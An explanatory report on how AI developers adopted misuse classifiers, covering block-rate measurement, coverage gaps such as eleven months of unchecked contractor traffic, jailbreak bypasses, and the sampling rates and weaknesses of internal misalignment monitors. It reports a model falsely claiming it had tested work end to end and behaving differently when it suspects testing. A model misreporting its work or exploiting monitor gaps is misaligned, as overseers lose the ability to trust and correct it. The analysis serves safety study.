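None of the seven criteria mentions a classifier. The criterion on layers of defence gives "harm refusal techniques" as one example and allows the company to bring in new technologies when they are ready. Anthropic could in principle have met the standard by training the guarded model better or by restricting who could use it. It kept a dangerous model, Mythos Preview, from the public for about two months by restricting access. OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk also doesn't specify a method, and neither did the White House's demand, as Sacks described it, that Anthropic fix Fable or withdraw it.

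The older ASL-2 standard was a little more specific. Alongside training models to refuse, it called for automated detection and enforcement by the company's trust and safety staff. Anthropic's policy therefore already included using software to look for misuse, but detecting misuse for staff to act on is very different from running a classifier that reads every token and cuts off an answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI also write their own frameworks, can revise them, and judge their own compliance, so a company could promise a level of protection because its researchers already had a technique that seemed likely to provide it. Anthropic's red teaming of classifiers in 2024 shows that it prepared early, but not whether the promise led to the technique or the technique made the promise easier to keep.

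The view also fails to explain much of the history. OpenAI's 2022 moderation filter and the first Llama Guard dealt mainly with hate, violence, sexual content and ordinary crime. Safety frameworks address catastrophic dangers, so they cannot explain why developers built those filters.

Commitments do seem to have affected speed, and the best evidence is Anthropic's security work. ASL-3 also required the company to protect its models' weights from theft. For the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. These controls have little in common with classifiers, yet the company had both ready for the same launch.

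Classifiers also fit some of the seven criteria better than the alternatives do. Because a classifier is separate from the model it guards, a developer can repair it promptly or switch it off for trusted users. These advantages come from the classifier's design, however, and Anthropic's policy would have accepted any other method that had them.

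## The view that the technique's design drove adoption

Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept their promises with other safeguards. On the design view, they chose classifiers because these were easier to add to a nearly finished model before its release date. Safeguards that change the model require more training and testing, whereas another team can build a classifier in parallel, try it on real traffic and attach it at the end. A classifier's task is also easy to specify, since people can write down what is forbidden and count how much gets through. If something goes wrong after launch, the developer can fix the classifier without changing the model. On this view, classifiers should spread quickly even among companies under little pressure, provided they are cheap enough to run on all traffic.

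No developer has set out this whole argument, though Anthropic has given parts of it as reasons for its choices.

### Modularity

A classifier that reads only text needs nothing else from the guarded model. The Frontier Model Forum calls such safeguards "system-level" because they filter the model's inputs and outputs without modifying its parameters. Constitutional classifiers require no change to how a developer fine-tunes the guarded model, which Sharma and colleagues say makes the classifiers more flexible and easier to deploy.

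Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, are the clearest example. For its *System Card* (2026) on the pair, Anthropic could measure dangerous capabilities on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, test jailbreak resistance on Fable 5 with them on, and apply most of its other findings to both.

Anthropic can also remove the classifiers for one field at a time. At launch, it gave its cybersecurity partners the model without the cyber classifiers. It planned a separate programme for biology researchers, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber ones. Training a different model for each group would have taken much more work. Anthropic has kept the arrangement since. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes that generation as one model with classifiers "superimposed" on Fable, and Anthropic's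 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions also share a model.

Anthropic has also changed Fable's safeguards between model releases. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and work on building frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips. Two days later, Anthropic changed the last of these safeguards so that flagged requests fell back to an Opus model. The narrower biology classifier of August 2026 took several weeks and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company mentions no change to Fable itself.

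Cunningham and colleagues' work suggests that a separate team can do most of this. Their paper credits people for the probes, the larger classifiers, the red teaming and the infrastructure, but nobody for training the guarded models. Across four designs, they protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 with classifiers built mainly from two generations of Claude Haiku. They could update the classifiers and the guarded models independently.

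Newer classifiers are less modular, however. A linear probe's weights fit the activations of only one model. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 activations per layer, would need 188,416 weights, one for each activation. On another model, the same weights would multiply unrelated numbers and produce a meaningless score. The researchers experimented with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system needed one that read Sonnet 4.5. Training a probe takes little computing power, but developers can't finish a probe until the guarded model is finished. The training examples can still be reused, because Sharma and colleagues' synthetic data can train both probes and separate classifiers.

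Even Fable's cyber safeguard, the best example of modularity, has a part that Anthropic can't move to another model unchanged, because the first stage of its cascade is one of these probes.

An exchange classifier can guard any model whose text it receives, but it needs the whole conversation and must score the answer as the model writes it. Developers therefore have to connect it to the chat system at several points. Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 people with work on the infrastructure for their probes and classifiers. For future work, they suggest letting classifier scores influence which words the guarded model generates, or training that model to resist attempts to disguise its answers. Either step would tie the classifier more closely to the model. Modularity thus explains the adoption of the early text-only classifiers better than that of the current designs.

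### From a written rule to a block rate

Misuse is a good target for classifiers because the harm is usually in the text. To see how a developer gets from a rule to a measurement, suppose a publisher offers a chatbot to readers of a detective novel and doesn't want it to reveal the murderer.

1. The publisher writes the rules. The chatbot may not name the murderer, confirm a correct guess or explain the decisive clue. It may discuss the setting, the author's life and the endings of other novels.
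2. A language model writes 2,000 questions with answers, half of them forbidden and half permitted. A French translation and a paraphrase of each bring the total to 6,000 examples, and every new version keeps the original's label.
3. The publisher trains a classifier on these examples.
4. For the test, staff write ten new questions that would spoil the ending, and a program rewords each in 60 ways that the training data did not include. An unguarded chatbot answers all 600. In 100 cases the answer doesn't give the murderer away, so the publisher drops those and keeps 500.
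5. The publisher runs the classifier on the 500 remaining attempts and on 10,000 ordinary questions from readers, and counts what it would block at different thresholds.

The invented results might look like this:

| Threshold | Spoiler attempts blocked | Block rate | Ordinary questions flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 490 of 500 | 98% | 120 of 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 470 of 500 | 94% | 30 of 10,000 | 0.3% |
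| 0.7 | 425 of 500 | 85% | 8 of 10,000 | 0.08% |

If the publisher will accept false positives on at most 0.5% of ordinary questions, it picks a threshold of 0.5 and reports a block rate of 94%.

Sharma and colleagues did much the same for chemical weapons. They set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts of types absent from the training data, excluding prompts that got no harmful answer even from an unguarded model. They tried different pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.

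Once a team has a number like this, it can work on improving it. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate when they were larger, trained on more data or trained with more kinds of data augmentation. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) labels the field's general approach "Engineering" and estimates that more than 100 people work full time in the field, which also includes other defences that run alongside a model. That many people could explain the fast progress by themselves, though they may have joined because progress was easy to measure.

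The block rate depends on how the answers are graded. Checking whether an answer names a murderer is easy, but deciding whether an answer about chemistry would help someone build a weapon takes judgement. The automated test counted an answer as harmful only if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, including at least two harmful topics. A stricter or looser cut-off would have produced a different block rate from the same answers.

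Misalignment is harder to turn into rules about text. During internal use before release, Mythos 5 once falsely reported to Anthropic staff that it had tested a piece of work from end to end. The same sentence would have been fine if the model had done the testing, so a classifier can't detect the problem from the sentence alone. It would also need a record of what the model did, which is the kind of evidence OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra uses.

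Tests for misalignment are also less reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often suspected it was being tested, sometimes without writing this down. A text classifier, by contrast, scores a text the same in a test as in real use. Sharma and colleagues think written rules could cover some misalignment too, but they tested theirs only on weapons.

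### Why cybersecurity fits less well

In cybersecurity, the same request can be legitimate or criminal. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, a staged attack that checks an organisation's defences | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
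| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A consultant hired to test a bank's defences and a thief planning to rob the bank could type the same request. The classifier would give both the same score *s(x)*, so no threshold could block one and allow the other. More training data wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the text. Anthropic instead lets organisations apply for access to Mythos, so part of the decision moves from the classifier to a check on the customer.

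Some categories also change over time, because Anthropic judges the search for software flaws by what other models can already find. When a competitor releases a stronger model, some of the classifier's training labels become wrong even though the labeled text hasn't changed.

Cyberattacks also take many steps, which makes a block rate harder to interpret. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. The block rate doesn't show what the model had achieved by then, though the early turns may have been harmless preparation. In a set of cyber evaluations that Anthropic published at launch, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress.

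Biology has some of the same trouble. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic points out that people with harmful aims can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research of this kind.

Classifiers therefore fit a narrow set of weapons questions best, and the fit gets worse as they cover more. Anthropic and OpenAI both extended them to cybersecurity anyway once their models became dangerous in that field, and Anthropic accepted a high rate of false positives to do it. This is a problem for the design view, because developers should have been slow to move into cybersecurity if fit had decided where they used classifiers.

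### Trying out a classifier before launch

In shadow deployment, where a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it, a developer can calculate what share of the traffic any threshold would have blocked:

*F(t)* = (number of exchanges with a score above *t*) / (total number of exchanges)

The developer can try out as many thresholds as it likes this way without refusing a single request.

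Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Sharma and colleagues had tested their second version on 5,000 stored conversations and estimated that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of that size would contain only two or three refusals, too few for a reliable estimate, but a month of live traffic contains enough.

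Shadow deployment can't show how much harm a classifier misses, because nobody knows which of the unflagged exchanges were harmful. It also can't show how people respond to a block. A real user might rephrase the question, and an attacker might try a different attack. Cunningham and colleagues needed paid attackers to study that.

A developer can also launch with a classifier that blocks too much and narrow it later, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It similarly chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 while it worked on the classifiers, because the model had greater cyber capabilities. Even so, those classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. This is the best direct evidence that design affected speed, because the company links an adjustable safeguard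 to an earlier release. But it concerns how fast Anthropic could release a model, not how fast it adopted constitutional classifiers, which it had already been using for a year.

### Rogers's five attributes

The American sociologist Everett Rogers studied why some innovations spread faster than others. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, Rogers identified five attributes that matter, all of them as potential users perceive them. Classifiers have most of these attributes:

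| Attribute | Meaning | How classifiers do | Do developers give it as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | It works better than what came before | Well, against jailbreaks | Yes |
| Compatibility | It fits existing practices and needs | Well, since model training can stay the same | Yes |
| Complexity | It is hard to understand or use, which slows adoption | Mixed: the idea is simple, but a robust system takes a lot of work | Partly: Sharma and colleagues call their approach simple |
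| Trialability | People can try it on a small scale first | Well, through shadow deployment | No, this is an inference from what Anthropic did |
| Observability | Other people can see the results | Poorly | No |

Sharma and colleagues first tried training the guarded model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but the training did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. They write that these limitations led them to explore classifiers. This is the most direct statement of why Anthropic's researchers chose the technique, and it concerns relative advantage in performance. They add that classifiers conveniently leave the model's training alone and let developers fix weaknesses quickly without collecting new data by hand. OpenAI also gives speed of revision as a reason for gpt-oss-safeguard. The ideas that a separate team saves time and that easy measurement attracted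 researchers are inferences.

Classifiers lack observability because their benefit is attacks that don't happen, and a blocked request rarely proves that the user meant harm. False positives, however, are obvious to everyone who gets one. Rogers observed that preventive innovations tend to spread slowly because their benefits are hard to see. Public contests and bounty programmes partly make up for this by giving other developers results to look at, but those results come from invited attackers, so they can't show how many real attacks a classifier has prevented.

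Design also explains the timing poorly. OpenAI's moderation filter in 2022 and Llama Guard in 2023 were already separate from the models they checked, but Anthropic first turned on its ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025, when it had a model it was worried about. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that the compute requirements and refusals of the system in the 2025 paper had made it less practical to deploy. Anthropic put constitutional classifiers on Opus 4 anyway, which suggests that the need for a safeguard outweighed these drawbacks.

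The design has also not led every developer to commit to the technique. In its overview of safeguards against biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum lists custom-trained classifiers among the measures that appear in some, but not all, of its members' safety frameworks.

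## The view that adoption is shallower than it looks

A third possibility is that adoption has been slower than the dates suggest. Developers copied basic safety classifiers quickly, because almost anyone can put a filter next to a chatbot. But the strong versions, built to withstand determined attackers, cover few kinds of harm, come from few developers and have missed some of those developers' own traffic. A free filter that scores insults and a cascade that cuts off an answer about nerve agents both count as safety classifiers, so the popularity of simple filters can make strong ones look more common than they are.

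The range of harms that classifiers cover is the easiest part of adoption to check. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers covered only biological weapons in May 2025 and did not cover cybersecurity or distillation until a year later. Conventional weapons came later still. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes customers who used Claude to write software for guided rockets, armed drones and air-defence targeting, and announces new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

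Constitutional classifiers went from paper to use on Claude Opus 4 in 111 days, but that deployment protected against only one kind of weapon. It is reasonable to start with the weapons that could kill the most people, and a narrow classifier also blocks fewer harmless requests.

### Eleven months of unchecked contractor traffic

Even for biological weapons, the classifiers did not cover everyone. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers on human feedback platforms, and use the results in training. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that its biology classifiers had not run on any traffic from these platforms between May 2025, when it first deployed models with the classifiers, and April 2026.

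According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. That is an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person, or eight a day for eleven months. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

When a blocking classifier flags an exchange, the system should stop the answer and record the event for review. The contractor traffic carried a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. If it had turned off only the blocking, the accumulating records of flagged but unblocked answers would probably have exposed the mistake. With the logging off as well, the only evidence was in the raw transcripts, which nobody had a reason to search. The models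 could still decline requests themselves, but they no longer had the classifier as an extra layer of protection.

Anthropic had also relied on outside vendors to vet contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the report's lower category of attacker. Constantin adds that, by Anthropic's own account, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

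Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the gap and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red teaming. That leaves 62 transcripts out of a very large amount of traffic, which suggests that few contractors, if any, were trying to build a weapon.

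The review covered what people typed but not what the models wrote back, so it could have missed a conversation in which innocent-looking questions drew out dangerous answers.

The limited abilities of models in that period may also have reduced the damage. Anthropic's September report puts Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well below the level needed to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. That assessment is less reassuring about novices, the people Anthropic had in mind when it put classifiers on Opus 4.

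In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is that other mistakes of this kind exist. A person who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have found a route that doesn't pass through them. Anthropic's risk report describes another such route: a few contractors obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview that let them talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. In the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, the company also changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

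The gap also affects the adoption lag. The lag is still 111 days for Anthropic's public products, but it is between 425 and 454 days, about four times as long, when counted to April 2026, when the classifiers began to cover contractors. Outsiders had no way to know about the longer lag until August 2026.

### Internal use and outside testers

Some traffic lacks full protection on purpose. Security organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models often get them with reduced cyber safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every attack. After incidents in these organisations' systems, Anthropic asked all such testers, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, to commit to a set of best practices. The company is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than it intends.

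Inside Anthropic, the main check on agents is a set of language models that read logged work afterwards and look for misalignment, such as deception or sabotage. They cannot block anything, and they read only part of the traffic. In July 2026, according to thezvi's summary of the risk report, the coverage for most internal users was:

| Internal traffic | Share that the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning from the most common agent software | All |
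| Other answers with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Exchanges in common coding software where the agent might take a significant action | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

Sampling can catch a habit, but it is poor at catching a single event. If monitors read a random share *q* of the traffic and a model misbehaves *n* times, the chance that they read at least one case is:

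*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 25%, ten incidents give a 94% chance. At 0.2%, ten incidents give only a 2% chance, and a 50% chance takes about 350 incidents. The real system does somewhat better because a second monitor, which also reads the prompt, checks anything flagged by the monitor that reads only answers.

Monitoring a case also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. A later stage filters the flags, and people then review about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. In tests, this filtering cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the correct flags for two kinds of misconduct. Anthropic has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

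These gaps matter less for misuse than the contractor gap did, because they do not give outside customers access to dangerous answers. But they show how long a missing safeguard can go unnoticed. thezvi also cites evaluations in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which Anthropic discovered only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

### What surveys reveal about other developers

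Anthropic looks bad here partly because it publishes its failures. A developer that has never checked its contractor traffic has no gap to report. Comparing developers therefore requires surveys, which mostly record what companies say they do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) reports that all the Forum's member companies have published frameworks committing them to safeguards against large-scale misuse. Only some of those frameworks include custom-trained classifiers, which supports the view that adoption is shallower than it looks. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which calls the field "nascent", covers safeguards that members were either using or researching, so a safeguard's inclusion does not mean it was protecting a product.

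A more recent survey, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, by Duan, Kara and colleagues, appeared in August 2026. It examines how frontier developers use five kinds of safeguard against attacks by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training the model after that stage to behave safely
- monitoring its use
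- controlling who has access
- testing the model before release

Of the five areas, classifiers belong mainly under monitoring. A developer could therefore do serious work in the other four and have no strong classifier. It could also use a general moderation filter for monitoring, and a simple count of developers that monitor would not distinguish that filter from a strong classifier. A useful survey would need to ask each developer which harms its classifiers cover, what share of traffic they check, whether they can stop an answer, and who has tried to break them.

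Outsiders can find out some of this by using the product, but only if its safeguards are visible. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it made the safeguard on requests about building frontier AI models invisible. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguard was designed to make the model less effective at that work without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company replaced it with a visible fallback after two days, but until then anyone counting on-screen notices would have missed one of Fable's four protected areas.

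Public evidence of strong classifiers against weapons or cyberattacks comes mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Adoption looks shallow when measured by the number of developers, but much deeper when measured by users, because these three companies serve a large share of the people who use the most capable models.

### Open-weight models can run without a guard

With a model such as Claude, the classifiers run on the provider's servers, out of the customer's reach. An open-weight model works differently. Suppose a company builds a chatbot from one and adds a guard model:

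1. The company's software receives a message and sends it to the guard.
2. If the guard rates it safe, the software sends it to the guarded model.
3. The software sends the model's answer back to the guard.
4. If the guard rates the answer safe, the software shows it to the user.

The guard and the guarded model are separate files, and each can run without the other. A chatbot still works if someone deletes steps 1 and 3, and someone who downloads only the guarded model has no guard to remove. A licence can require a guard, but the developer that released the weights usually cannot see whether the person running them complies.

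A guard model protects against misuse only if the operator chooses to install it. A bank that runs an open model has good reasons to stop its customers from getting abusive or illegal answers. But a person who downloads the same model to plan an attack is both operator and user, and has no reason to install a guard.

One of the cases in Anthropic's September report shows how easily people can combine hosted and self-hosted models. A user in China used Claude to build targeting software that ranked an opponent's radars and missile sites for attack, and connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts, but it had no control over the self-hosted model.

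Open models are also less than a year behind closed models in capability, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If that holds, a classifier on a leading closed model delays wide access to a dangerous capability by some months, after which people can run a similar model without a classifier. That delay is still valuable because defenders can use it to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders. But counting only closed models would overstate how much of the world's AI use classifiers cover.

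Download figures for guard models do not fill this gap. If one company's automated tests download a guard 50 times a day, they add 1,500 downloads in a month without the guard checking any real messages. Another company might download it once, copy it to 2,000 servers and check a billion messages, yet add only one download to the count. The count also includes downloads by researchers who compare guards and developers who try one and give up.

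Researchers could measure adoption better by sampling products built on open models and asking their operators whether a guard runs by default, what it checks and what happens when it flags something. Sending test prompts to the products would be easier but less informative, because a refusal could come from the guard or from the model's own training.

### Outside tests of deployed classifiers

Where strong classifiers do run, the evidence on robustness is mixed. In a bug bounty for Claude Fable 5, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made partial progress towards one.

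A thousand hours without a success is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. If people of the same skill found one every 330 hours on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours. A criminal group or a government could spend far more time than that. The result also depends on who takes part, so a clean result from a bounty programme is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do. According to thezvi, the August risk report suggests that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, including its bug bounties. Anthropic plans to make its internal red team better at this than all its bounty participants combined.

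The most damaging academic result is still the May 2026 attack on Anthropic's deployed biology classifier, which showed that a classifier in daily use had a serious vulnerability about a year after Anthropic first deployed this kind of classifier. The attack was published before Fable 5's broader classifiers came out, so it doesn't show that the same method would work now. Amazon bypassed the Fable 5 cyber classifiers within days of launch, although Anthropic disputes the importance of that bypass.

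Figures for safeguards in general are no better. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success would be about 7%, and an attacker with 50 attempts would get through 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some attackers learn from failure and others keep repeating an idea that cannot work. The figure comes from a passage about training models to resist attacks, so it is weak evidence about classifiers in particular.

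After the dispute over Amazon's report, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company is now more likely to learn of weaknesses, so the number of known jailbreaks could rise even as the classifiers improve. A simple count of findings would therefore be a bad measure of progress.

### Can classifiers slow attackers down enough?

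Developers reply that a classifier only has to make an attack slow and difficult enough for the company to notice and ban the attacker before the attack succeeds. They argue that the universal jailbreaks experts eventually find do not show that the protection is shallow, because an ordinary attacker would be flagged hundreds of times before finding one.

The argument is strongest when an attacker needs many attempts. Suppose that each blocked request has a 2% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who needs 100 blocked requests to find a way through has an 87% chance of being banned first, while one who needs only five has a 10% chance. The defence therefore works much better against a beginner experimenting on the live product than against an expert who already has a working method. It also depends completely on someone reviewing the blocked requests. On Anthropic's contractor traffic,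 where nothing was logged, the chance of a ban would have been close to zero after any number of attempts.

Anthropic's September report allows a partial test against real cases, all from between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (ABC News, 2026) describes one clear block, in which Anthropic's systems refused to help a user with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The company acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines, so nobody can be sure that the block prevented an attack. Anthropic told Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, that before this report no company had publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing its models to develop such weapons.

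Safeguards worked less well in a case from Yemen, where a group developing a guided rocket and a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic later found and banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

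The blocks may have slowed this group, and the investigation ended its access. But detection came after the group had finished much of the work, which is too late if the aim is to keep people from getting the help at all.

Speed is an even bigger problem in cybercrime. Anthropic found criminals, apparently linked to a group called ShinyHunters, who went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also spent roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. A week-long investigation may be fast enough to stop a weapons programme that needs years, but it is too slow when a company's data can be stolen within hours, so a classifier has to block requests for these attacks immediately.

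Some misuse shows few signs that a classifier could detect. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Each request looked like ordinary office work, so Anthropic had to consider the whole pattern, including briefings in which the user described how to get around European export controls.

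Biosecurity specialists have read the report more favourably. Stiefel, who directs biological policy at a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the report's most encouraging part was that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the attempts and used them to improve its safeguards. That is true of every case in the report because a company can describe only the misuse it has found. Such a report therefore cannot show what share of misuse the company catches.

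Nearly all the cases in the report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and notes that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The report contains no other misuse of these models except one case of illicit distillation. This is the best real-world evidence that strong classifiers deter or stop attackers. However, Fable was open to the public for only about 65 of the 274 days the report covers, and thezvi describes its adoption as relatively low. Criminals may also have stayed with cheaper models that already did what they needed.

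A newer method suggests how much the older checks missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude judges each conversation right after it answers. A short added instruction has Claude report whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. Because the guarded model does the judging, the system is not a safety classifier in the usual sense. It also acts too late to block the answer it judges.

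On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of the rest, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. That would be far too many for automatic blocking, but it is workable for choosing which conversations to examine further. The stronger classifier's labels were the reference, so these figures leave out any misuse that both methods missed.

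Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The reply that attackers give themselves away was therefore too optimistic about at least some of them, even at a company with several layers of monitoring. Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers, which may now catch some of the misuse they missed before.

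## How much classifiers cost in computing, refusals and lost capability

Developers may have adopted classifiers because they are easy to add, but will leave them on only if the drawbacks are small enough. Developers pay for extra computing power, and users may wait longer for an answer or for the model's release. Classifiers also block some harmless requests and keep people with legitimate work in a restricted field from using everything the model can do. Anthropic has cut the computing cost so far that it hardly matters, but blocked requests and lost capability are still a real burden, mostly for biologists, security specialists and some programmers.

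### Computing power

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that the second version of their classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power than the guarded model alone and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A company that spends $100 million a year on running a model would pay almost $24 million more for the added computing. Cunningham and colleagues write that these increases "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

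A year later, their own final system had a flag rate of 0.05% and needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of their exchange classifier. That baseline is generous to the new system, because the exchange classifier needed half as much computing again as the pair of classifiers it replaced. The paper gives these figures for the four designs:

| Design | Computing power (original pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
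|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 1/29 as much compute as the original pair of classifiers. If that pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model, as the 2025 version did, the final system would add about 0.8%.

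Part of the saving came from newer models and better software, which reduced the computation for the larger classifier to a third, not counting what the cascade saved. The linear probe gave the biggest single saving. It reuses computation the guarded model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

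Refusals fell much less than the two headline figures suggest. The 0.38 was an increase over the unguarded model in a sample of stored conversations, while the 0.05% was the share of live queries that the new system would have refused. The table allows a fairer comparison with the rebuilt version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two designs before it. These classifiers covered only CBRN weapons, a much narrower field than the one Anthropic later covered on Claude Fable 5.

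Months before Anthropic published the system that needs less computing, it was already using constitutional classifiers on Claude Opus 4, so the savings in computing cannot explain that first deployment. They may explain why the company could later check for more kinds of harm.

### Delay

Classifiers that score an answer as the guarded model writes it can add little delay. An exchange classifier would be slow if it had to reprocess the whole conversation for every new batch of tokens. Prompt caching, which stores the processing of earlier text, lets it process only the new part. In the final system, about 5.5% of exchanges also go to a second classifier. If that check delayed an answer by one second (an invented figure), the average delay across all exchanges would be 0.055 seconds, though the people affected would wait the full second.

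A late release, like that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, makes users wait far longer. Anthropic avoided such a delay with Fable 5 by launching it with a biology classifier that it knew was too broad. Everyone got the model sooner, but the classifier blocked biologists' requests.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Even a flag rate of 0.05% can matter, depending on how rare harmful requests are and how long people use the model. Two examples with assumed numbers show why.

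In the first, one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. Out of 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it flags 5,000 exchanges in total:

95 / 5,000 = 1.9%

Only about 2% of the flags are correct, and the other 4,905 are false positives. If harmful exchanges were ten times as common, 19% of the flags would be correct. A developer that banned people after a single flag would therefore mostly ban innocent users.

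The second illustration concerns one person's session. If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one interruption in 100 exchanges is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

About one session in 20 is interrupted. For an AI agent that works through 1,000 exchanges, the chance rises to 39%.

Real errors cluster around certain subjects, so they are not independent. Suppose the average flag rate is 0.05% per exchange, and all the flags fall on the 1% of sessions that deal with chemistry. The rate in those sessions is then 5% per exchange, and more than 99% of 100-exchange chemistry sessions are interrupted, while sessions on other subjects never are. A product can therefore have a low average flag rate and still be nearly useless to chemists.

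### Claude Fable 5 in use

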